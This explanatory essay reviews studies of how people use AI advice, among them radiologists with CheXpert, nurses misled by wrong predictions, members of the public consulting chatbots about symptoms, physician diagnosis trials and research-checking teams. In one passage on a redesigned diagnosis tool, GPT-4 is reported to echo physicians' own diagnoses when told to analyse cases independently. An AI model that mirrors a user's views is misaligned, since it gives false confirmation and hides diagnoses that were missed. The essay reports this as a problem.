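A person who first estimates 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 118 has moved 30% of the way towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.3. That is close to the usual average, according to Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019) in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this tendency to favour one's own estimate over advice "egocentric discounting".

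How much discounting costs depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose a person's estimates have a typical error of 10, and the adviser's errors are independent of theirs:

| | Adviser equally accurate | Adviser's typical error half as large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 10 | 10 |
| Advice alone | 10 | 5 |
| Person gives the advice a weight of 0.3 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Person gives the advice the best weight | 7.1 (weight 0.5) | 4.5 (weight 0.8) |

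People lose very little accuracy by discounting advice from someone as accurate as they are. When the adviser is much more accurate, a person who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 still improves, but remains much less accurate than the advice alone. Human-AI teams show the same pattern of augmentation without synergy on average.

People may favour their own opinion over an adviser's because they know the reasons for their own but not for the adviser's (Yaniv and colleagues, 2012). The same paper reports that people who get several opinions give them about the same total weight, whether there are two or eight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found that only information suggesting how good the adviser was independently predicted how much people used advice.

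Discounting advice may be sensible outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, accepts that participants in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but points out that trusting others too much can be very harmful in everyday life. This defence seems weaker when the advice comes from an AI with a known error rate and no interests of its own.

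### Chess players with a strong adviser

Most of those experiments used questions on which participants had no special knowledge. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, instead tested 102 regular players at chess tournaments in Lebanon. The players judged which side was ahead in a position, and by how much, choosing from four answers. They then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. At the end, the researchers picked one answer at random and paid $10 if it was right.

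The advisers were human. One was an International Master, rated higher than any participant, who had judged 75% of the positions correctly. The other was a casual player who had judged only 15% correctly, fewer than random guessing would give. Some participants knew which adviser they had, and others knew only that the two were equally likely.

| Participants | Right before the master's advice | Right after it | Further gain if they had followed the more accurate source |
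| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger half | 41.2% | 50.8% | 22.0 points |
| Weaker half | 32.9% | 42.5% | 30.0 points |

Both groups improved by 9.6 points but remained far below the master's 75%. The last column compares the players with a simple rule of following the adviser whenever the adviser is likely to be more accurate than they are. The weaker players lost more by not following it, but the researchers planned this analysis only after seeing how little advice people took.

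When players knew that the advice came from the master and disagreed with it, the weaker half kept their own answer 47% of the time and the stronger half 53%, so the weaker players were no more stubborn. The weaker players lost more by keeping their answers because those answers were worse. They also compromised more often, moving towards the master's answer without adopting it in 12% of these disagreements. Compromising is a reasonable way to combine two estimates of a number, but a poor way to choose when only one of four options earns money.

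The players might have accepted more advice from a computer. Bouacida and colleagues chose human advisers partly because chess players already treat engine analysis as the gold standard, and the study used engine evaluations to decide which answers were right.

### Radiologists with an AI better than most of them

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed study of how professionals use an AI's predictions. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, they recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists examined chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They gave the probability of each possible condition and, for each one, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

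The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and also gave a probability for each condition. It used only the image, whereas radiologists normally also have the patient's clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The researchers gave radiologists the X-ray alone or together with the history, the AI's predictions, or both.

They did this in three ways:

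- 159 radiologists read 15 different patients under each of the four conditions, in random order.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then read them again with it.

The first version avoids any influence from earlier readings of the same patient. The other two show what the same radiologist believed about the same patient with and without the AI.

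Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to estimate the probability of each condition in every case. They counted a condition as present if the average estimate was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this study therefore means agreement with those specialists.

#### What the AI changed

For the two main groups of conditions, the AI had an AUC of 0.85, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. This was better than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's probability and the AI's would have scored 0.88.

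When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's. But on average they got no closer to the specialists' verdict, and they took about 4% longer, or roughly 7 seconds per patient. The clinical history, in contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The researchers gave a random subset of the radiologists cash bonuses for accuracy, but these made no significant difference.

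Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it gave a condition a probability below 20%, though the AI alone did better still. Seeing it made them less accurate when the predicted probability was in the middle of the range.

#### The Bayesian benchmark

More information should never make a careful reasoner worse on average, because they can always disregard it. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence by Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, the rule is

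new odds = odds from one's own information × likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if they don't. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of the condition at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the likelihood ratio is 6, the new odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

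The researchers allowed for people who give either source the wrong weight:

log(new odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b = d = 1. In the version that best described the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. Those weights would move the radiologist in the example from 20% to only 32%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect". *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found it.

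Underweighting the AI can't by itself explain why it sometimes made radiologists' decisions worse. A person who gives their own information full weight and the AI too little adjusts their judgement in the right direction, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a person changes a decision only when they should. The radiologists fit this description fairly well, because d, the weight they gave their own information, was close to 1. They must therefore have made a second error.

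#### Counting the same evidence twice

The second error is treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own information. Both come from the same X-ray, so the right likelihood ratio for the prediction depends on what the radiologist has already seen.

Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and the AI gives one patient a 30% probability of having it. By itself, this prediction is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. But the radiologist has already put the probability at 60% because of a large shadow on the image. If the AI usually gives such images much more than 30% when the condition is present, its low prediction is a reason to doubt that the shadow is a sign of the condition, and the radiologist should lower their estimate. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent of their own estimate raises it instead, to 78% with full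 weights or to 64% with the weights from the study.

The radiologists behaved this way. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities with the AI than without it, although under Bayes' rule they should have reported lower ones.

To work out how far each prediction should have moved a radiologist, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones. They could then sort the cases by what happens if someone treats the AI as independent:

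| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Change in average error with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves in the right direction, but no further than they should | 25.1% | 0.095 lower |
| Moves in the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | 0.032 higher |
| Moves in the wrong direction | 22.5% | 0.042 higher |

The error here is the distance between the reported probability and the verdict, which counts as 0 or 1, and it averaged 0.22 across the study. Weighting the last column by the shares gives a change of about +0.002, which is almost zero. Small losses on most of the assessments cancel a large gain on the other quarter.

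The evidence for the two errors is good but not conclusive. The researchers hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance, and their preferred model gives an improvement of only 0.018 in the first row, where they observed 0.095. They also appear to have sorted the cases by the same unaided readings that they used as the baseline. A more ordinary reading tends to follow an unusually good one, so some of the pattern in the table could arise without any AI. That objection doesn't apply to the finding that uncertain predictions did harm, because the researchers sorted those cases by the AI's prediction, which was the same in both conditions.

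It's also unclear whether radiologists made these errors because they reasoned badly or because they reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. They had seen its track record and 50 example cases beforehand, and in a survey afterwards only 16% thought it was inaccurate. About half (48%) did better with the AI than without it. Experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who gained. Agarwal and colleagues cite Martin's reanalysis of their data, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more.

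How much there was to gain from combining the radiologists' judgement with the AI's predictions depends on the comparison. Combining them by Bayes' rule would have produced much smaller errors than the radiologists made, but the best combination's AUC was only 0.03 higher than that of the AI alone. Given how the radiologists actually used the predictions, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

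### What happens with practice

An experiment with an unfamiliar tool may exaggerate how much people underuse it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

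The fall from 30% to 12% could equally mean that the radiologists learned to use good advice (s rose) or that they stopped catching false alarms (t fell), and a rate of agreement can't distinguish between the two. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, makes the same criticism of studies that count only how often people side with the AI. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, though deaths are a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy.

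### When others can see who used the AI

People may also reject advice they believe is right, because they worry about how accepting it will look. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to identify objects in 50 blurred photographs. The photographs and the AI came from Steyvers and colleagues' study. Workers first gave their own answer, then could switch to the AI's if it was different. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

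Everyone earned $10 and had a chance of a second job at double the pay. Their chance depended partly on a score from a human-resources specialist, who saw how accurate each worker had been and, for a random two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was told to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the task with the same AI.

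| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it differed | 64% | 56% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose switching was visible rejected more advice without becoming more selective, and their final accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Almog reversed a random 14% of the switches in the results of workers whose switching was hidden. This reduced their average gain from the AI from 23.8 to 20.4 points, almost the same as the 20.3 points that workers with visible switching gained.

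Visibility explains only part of the gap between the workers and the AI. Workers whose switching was visible finished 8.6 points below the AI, and those who could switch unseen still finished 5.9 points below it. Both groups did far better than they would have alone, so concern about appearances reduced the teams' gain from using the AI but came nowhere near eliminating it.

The workers had reason to worry. Almog later asked some of them to rate other workers' records, with pay that depended on picking people who would be accurate. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a record's score by about 1 point, while each extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. If the specialist had scored people this way, a worker who wanted the highest score should have followed the AI only when they were less than 49% confident in their own answer (0.85 − 0.36 = 0.49). Without the penalty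 for switching, the threshold would have been 85%.

People who switch may be penalised for reasons other than prejudice against AI. A worker who switches often must have given many first answers that differed from the AI's, and most of those were probably wrong. The number of switches is therefore also a sign of how good someone is without help. Almog's explanation is that workers fear seeming to lack confidence in their judgement. When workers chose a trait for their public feedback, 26% of those whose switching was visible picked confidence in their judgement, compared with 12% of the others. However, they had just read that heavy AI use might concern future employers, which could have influenced the choice.

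Some workers also learned that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork. This made no detectable difference to how often they switched. Keeping individual switching rates private might work better, but the employer would lose a way to notice people who accept all advice without checking it.

### Nurses who followed wrong predictions

The opposite error is to follow wrong advice. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses (*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, AI Frontiers, 2025). Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. The ratings ran from 0 to 10 (*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Ohio State University, 2025). Good performance meant high concern for patients who were about to need emergency care and low concern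 for the others.

Participants worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

The measure seems to be how well participants separated emergencies from other patients, so it can fall by more than 100%. Suppose that without AI they rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a difference of 3 points. A fall of 100% would mean that they rate both groups the same, and a fall of 120% that they are slightly more worried about the patients who are safe. Morey and colleagues report that participants made such mistakes even on routine cases that nurses without AI handled easily.

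The notes did little to prevent this. All participants could see the patient's vital signs and test results, and in some cases the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. Rayo says in Ohio State University's account that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and the researchers don't think that participants had stopped trying.

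These figures don't show that the AI made participants worse overall. The researchers deliberately included cases on which it failed badly, and most participants were students. If every prediction led to either the largest gain (60%) or the largest loss (108%), the AI would improve average performance as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading, and only a very poor AI would be wrong that often.

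People can trust an AI both too much and too little if they can't tell which of its advice is good. The nurses seemed to trust the AI too much and the radiologists too little, but the radiologists also became less accurate when the AI's predictions were uncertain. Telling people to trust the AI more would probably raise s and lower t, and telling them to trust it less would do the reverse. In the example with the 27 and 7 questions, an increase in s is worth almost four times as much as an equal increase in t. A hospital might still prefer the higher t, because the 7 questions could include the patients whose emergencies the AI misses.

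## What gets lost between a user and a chat assistant

The radiologists and nurses didn't have to ask for advice. The AI already had the patient's data, and its prediction appeared on the screen. Someone using a chat assistant such as ChatGPT has to describe the case first and then find what they need in the reply. The assistant can improve the result only if the user manages to

- notice which facts matter,
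- tell the model about them,
- get an answer they can use,
- recognise which part of it is right,
- act on that part.

Most tests of medical AI give the model a complete written case and grade its answer. The person who wrote the case has already noticed and described the relevant details, and the grader knows which answer to look for. A model can score over 90% on such a test and still be little help to a patient who forgets to mention a symptom.

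### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's accuracy carries over to its users' decisions. Between August and October 2024, they gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios to read as if they were the patient. Participants chose the health service they needed, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led them to that choice.

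Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right service for each. Four others listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant's answer on conditions counted as right if it named at least one on that list.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

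| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |
| Control group | about 47% | no detectable difference from people using a model |

The 47% is an estimate from the published odds of identifying conditions correctly, which were 1.76 times higher in the control group than among people using a model. The chatbots therefore left people worse at identifying conditions than their usual sources did, but made no detectable difference to how often they chose the right service. Across all groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time and tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

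The control group had a good alternative to the chatbot, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot is worse than no help at all. People in the control group could also choose a source they knew well, whereas the others had to use the chatbot at least once per scenario. Still, most people would use a search engine if they didn't ask a chatbot, so this is the comparison that matters when choosing between them.

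The participants don't seem to have noticed the problem. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical questions.

### Two large losses

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario. People then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. Roughly,

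95% × 72% × 50% = 34%

where 95% is the models' accuracy on complete cases, 72% is the share of that accuracy that survived the conversation, and 50% is the share of relevant suggestions that reached the final answer. The true last figure may be lower, because some people probably named a condition that the model hadn't mentioned.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of those users added symptoms later, but the other nine never did. One person given the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

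Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had started suddenly. That person was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. The researchers treat this as an inconsistency in the model, but the second person had also left out a fact that GPT-4o could have obtained by asking how the headache began.

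The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing symptoms. In one conversation, the model gave part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number, though the participants were in the UK. In two others, the model gave a correct answer first and added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Some users narrowed the conversation by asking questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

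The loss after the conversation was larger. The models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.3 conditions, and 39% of those were on the list. Someone picking from the model's suggestions at random would have been right 34% of the time, so participants did barely better than chance at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. This may be a different problem from the radiologists' underweighting of advice, since many participants had no firm opinion to defend.

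The scoring makes this second loss look somewhat larger than it was. There was no penalty for listing wrong conditions, so a participant who copied down every condition in the conversation would have been scored as correct about 69% of the time. The models alone may have benefited from the same rule if they listed more conditions than people did.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge and consulted each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time. That is far more often than real people did, but about a third lower than the models' accuracy on complete cases, so part of the loss occurs even without a human user. Neither the simulated patients' scores nor the models' scores on exam questions predicted which scenarios real users would find difficult. In several cases, a model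 scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about a condition, while people using that model for the matching scenario scored below 20%.

### Physicians with GPT-4

GPT-4 hardly helped the physicians in the diagnosis trial mentioned earlier, even though physicians should be better than members of the public at noticing what matters and judging the answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

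In a study by Goh and colleagues, physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had carefully developed the prompt for the AI-alone condition and entered each case along with the questions, but the physicians wrote their own prompts without any training. The researchers suggest that better prompting might have closed the gap, though they didn't test this.

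Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the trial took place in late 2023 and 14 of the 50 physicians had used the chatbot once or never. The trial was also too small to rule out a useful gain, with an estimated benefit of 2 points and an interval from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain.

#### The same cases with a different tool

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same six cases and the same scoring with 70 other physicians. The model was again GPT-4, but the researchers had written standing instructions for this task. Physicians pasted the whole case into the tool instead of describing it themselves. The tool then produced five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. It could also show a table comparing the physician's diagnoses with its own, with the points for and against each.

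One group of physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the chat and revised their answers after seeing the AI's analysis. Their initial answers were scored to measure how physicians did without AI.

A different trial tested ordinary GPT-4 on a different kind of question. For *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients, for example which tests to order and whether to treat or wait, as more information about each patient arrived. The results of the three trials were:

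| Task and tool | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis, ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis, redesigned tool, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% |
| Diagnosis, redesigned tool, physician first | 75% | 82% | 87–90% |
| Management, ordinary GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

All three later comparisons show augmentation, and none shows synergy.

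Everett and colleagues credit the redesign, since GPT-4 alone did about as well as it had in the first trial. With the case pasted in, physicians didn't have to work out what to tell the model, and the comparison table made it easier to see where the two opinions differed. Physicians could benefit from the tool without being good at prompting. A third of those who answered first typed nothing beyond the required material, yet all of that group changed at least one answer.

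However, neither trial randomly assigned physicians to the ordinary or the redesigned version, and the trials differed in other ways. About 39% of the physicians in the later trial used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the first. According to the later trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a facilitator also demonstrated the procedure at the start of every session. The 6.8-point gain for physicians who answered first lies within the first trial's interval of −4 to 8, so the two results are less contradictory than they look. Some of that gain may also have come from a second try at the case.

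The redesign introduced a new problem. GPT-4 was instructed to analyze the case independently before comparing its answers with the physician's, but it didn't do this reliably. When the pasted text included the physician's three diagnoses, all three appeared in the AI's own list in 48% of the cases the researchers checked. When the AI went first, its list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. A physician who gets their own ideas back may take this as confirmation, and the AI is less likely to supply a diagnosis they missed. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physician's score rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

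#### A different kind of question

The management trial produced a gain without a redesign. The 2026 review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists possible reasons why its result differed from the diagnosis trial's: the task, the available information, the scoring, and how physicians used the model.

The scoring probably contributed to the gain. Physicians earned points for appropriate suggestions and lost none for bad ones, so they could add GPT-4's ideas to their own without choosing between them. Answers written with GPT-4 also tended to be longer, and the estimated gain falls from 6.5 points to 3.7 after adjusting for length. The smaller figure isn't necessarily the right one, because longer answers can be better. Graders rated the likelihood of harm about the same in both groups.

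Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. They scored about 3.2 points per minute, compared with 3.1 without it, so most of the advantage disappears if time is limited, though most patients would presumably prefer the better plan even if it took longer.

#### Training, inexperience and advice without prompting

The largest gain among qualified physicians comes from a trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports that those with GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those using conventional resources. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specifies that all participants would first complete at least ten hours of training in using the model, writing prompts and judging the output.

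Both groups in Pakistan had the training, so the 28-point difference measures what GPT-4o adds for trained physicians. How much they would have gained without training is unknown, so the result doesn't show that training solved the problem in the first American trial. The physicians in Pakistan may also have had more to gain than the American physicians, who scored 74% without AI, though the scores may not be directly comparable. Training also doesn't remove the danger of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians who had been through AI training.

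Inexperienced users can gain even more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students worked on three cases of joint and immune disease. Those with GPT-4o put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The students with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, which suggests synergy, although three cases are limited evidence.

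Unlike Bean and colleagues' participants, the students had enough medical knowledge to follow the answer. They also worked from written cases. Users may therefore benefit most when they know enough to describe the problem and check the reply, but not enough to solve it alone.

The format of the answer also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that format had a large overall effect in a radiology experiment. A standard answer from the model raised physicians' accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, though neither gain was statistically significant.

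Another approach is to have the AI transcribe a consultation as it happens and show the doctor possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested such a system in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the system and 62.3% without it. Consultations took about 11% longer with the system.

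The doctors didn't have to write prompts, and the suggested questions could bring out facts that the patient hadn't volunteered. The comparison favors the system, though, because doctors without it couldn't look anything up. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the system. In consultations where the system's main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnoses matched that suggestion 56% of the time when they could see it and 39% when they couldn't. That difference could be due to chance, but it is large enough to be worrying.

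### Checking other people's research

Medical questions usually fit into a few paragraphs. Checking whether a published study is correct means comparing an article with its data and hundreds of lines of code, so the user has far more to communicate to the assistant. For *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues organised seven events in 2024 where 288 researchers checked studies in 103 teams, usually of three. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science article using the original data and code, look for errors, and propose two further analyses to test whether the conclusions held up.

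The researchers randomly assigned teams to work without AI, with ChatGPT (GPT-4 or GPT-4o) as an assistant, or under ChatGPT's direction. In the AI-led teams, people could not read the article, the code or the data themselves. They uploaded the files and asked ChatGPT what to do. If ChatGPT couldn't run the analysis itself, they ran the code it gave them.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
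| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to do so | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further analyses | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams. A major error is one that could affect the study's conclusions, such as a wrongly defined variable. No other difference between these two groups was statistically significant.

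Because 94% of human-only teams reproduced the results, AI had almost no room to improve that outcome. It had plenty of room to improve error detection, since teams missed about 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about. AI-assisted teams missed a slightly larger share of these errors than human-only teams, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

This makes the result for major errors less secure. Comparing the averages gives a p-value of 0.049, and adjusting for the event, the software and the teams' experience lowers it to 0.006. The number of errors also varied greatly between human-only teams, so a few very successful teams may account for much of the gap.

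If the gap is real, it may be because assisted teams read less of the code themselves. A researcher has to suspect something before asking ChatGPT about a particular passage, so these teams could miss mistakes they might have stumbled on by reading every line. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people may have shifted some of the responsibility to the AI. Neither explanation fits neatly with their finding that assisted teams sending more prompts tended to find more errors, though that pattern wasn't statistically significant either.

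In focus groups the following year, participants from AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped things up, but the measured times show no such gain. AI-led participants described long rounds of debugging and growing tired of writing prompts, and the software developers lost time in similar ways.

In the AI-led teams, ChatGPT depended on people to pass files and error messages back and forth, and those people weren't allowed to use what they knew about the study. These teams therefore don't quite show how ChatGPT performs alone, because some of their failures may have come from this arrangement rather than from limits in its ability to check research.

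### What newer models can fix

Nearly all of these results come from GPT-4 and other models released in 2023 or 2024, even in studies published in 2026. The 37% for AI-led teams is certainly out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Current coding agents can open the files, run the code and respond to error messages without a person in between.

Models' medical knowledge has improved too. epocrates, a medical information service, reports that a newer model scored a median of 89% on management cases, compared with 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians without it. The physicians' scores match the medians in the management trial described above, in which GPT-4 alone averaged 44%. The newer model scored about twice as high as GPT-4, but the figures don't include physicians using the newer model.

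Those physicians had little to gain from GPT-4, which was only 8 points better than they were. With a model that is 55 points better, a physician who closed just a fifth of the gap would gain 11 points. Better models should therefore increase augmentation on tasks where the old model lacked the necessary knowledge, even if people remain poor at using them. But the team could still fall further behind the AI working alone.

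Naming a condition in Bean and colleagues' study was a different kind of task, because the models already did it almost perfectly when they had all the facts. The earlier multiplication shows what would happen if each step improved separately:

| Improvement | Calculation | Users who name a relevant condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% × 72% × 50% | 34% |
| Model is perfect on complete cases | 100% × 72% × 50% | 36% |
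| Model obtains nearly all the missing facts | 95% × 95% × 50% | 45% |
| Users adopt 90% of relevant suggestions | 95% × 72% × 90% | 62% |
| Both of the last two | 95% × 95% × 90% | 81% |

More medical knowledge adds only 2 points here. A newer model could still raise the other two figures by asking better questions, giving the same answer to similar descriptions and making clear which condition is most likely. It may also avoid faults like the inconsistent advice about the headache and the wrong phone numbers. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit.

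A model can ask whether a headache came on suddenly, but it can't make a patient remember, or go to hospital when advised to. Greater fluency could also make its remaining mistakes harder to spot. Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that teams with generative AI still do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, argue that better models need to come with new ways for people and AI to work together. The diagnosis trials give this some support, since GPT-4 helped more in the later one even though the model was no more capable.

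Better models may help the public most with choosing a health service. The 2024 models recommended the right service only 56% of the time when given the complete scenario, so many users would have gone to the wrong place even if they had described everything and followed the advice exactly.

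## Ways of dividing the work that do improve results

In most of the experiments so far, a person saw AI advice on every case and made every decision. An organisation can instead let the AI decide some cases, give others to a person, and combine the two only where both add something. *Deferral* is a rule that sends each case to either the human or the AI instead of having both judge it. It is one form of the division of labour that was associated with better team results in AutoAnalysis.

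### A deferral rule step by step

Suppose a company has 100 past cases with known right answers. It sorts them by the AI's confidence and counts how many each arrangement gets right (the numbers are invented):

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI alone | Person alone | Person who sees the AI's advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 90% | 50 | 48 | 41 | 45 |
| 70% to 90% | 30 | 24 | 23 | 26 |
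| Below 70% | 20 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| All cases | 100 | 84 | 79 | 85 |

Showing the person advice on every case gives 85 right answers out of 100. The company can get 89 by choosing the best arrangement in each row. The AI decides the 50 cases where it is most confident and gets 48 right, the person decides the next 30 with advice and gets 26 right, and the person decides the last 20 alone and gets 15 right.

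The person is less accurate than the AI overall, but the rule depends on their accuracy falling more slowly than the AI's as the AI becomes less confident. If the AI's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the AI would be right on about 84% of the cases in every row, and the company would have no reason to give any of them to a person working alone.

The rule should also account for the person's time. If the AI decides everything above 70% and the person handles only the last 20 cases, the team gets 87 right. Involving the person in the middle 30 cases adds two right answers but takes five hours, at 10 minutes a case.

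Finally, the company should test its thresholds on new cases. It picked them because they worked well on these 100, so they will probably do a little worse on the next 100.

### Which statements should people check?

Agarwal and colleagues designed and tested a rule of this kind in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the fact-checking study mentioned earlier. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could look things up. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave a probability x that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements with x = 70% were true.

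If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. Let V(x) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see the probability x. The AI should decide alone when

V(x) < max{x, 1 − x}

and a person should decide otherwise. To design the policy, the researchers therefore had to measure only V(x) and how often the AI gives each probability. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on its wording or on which other cases the AI has already decided.

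In the first experiment, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. Some of the estimates were:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone | People who see the probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

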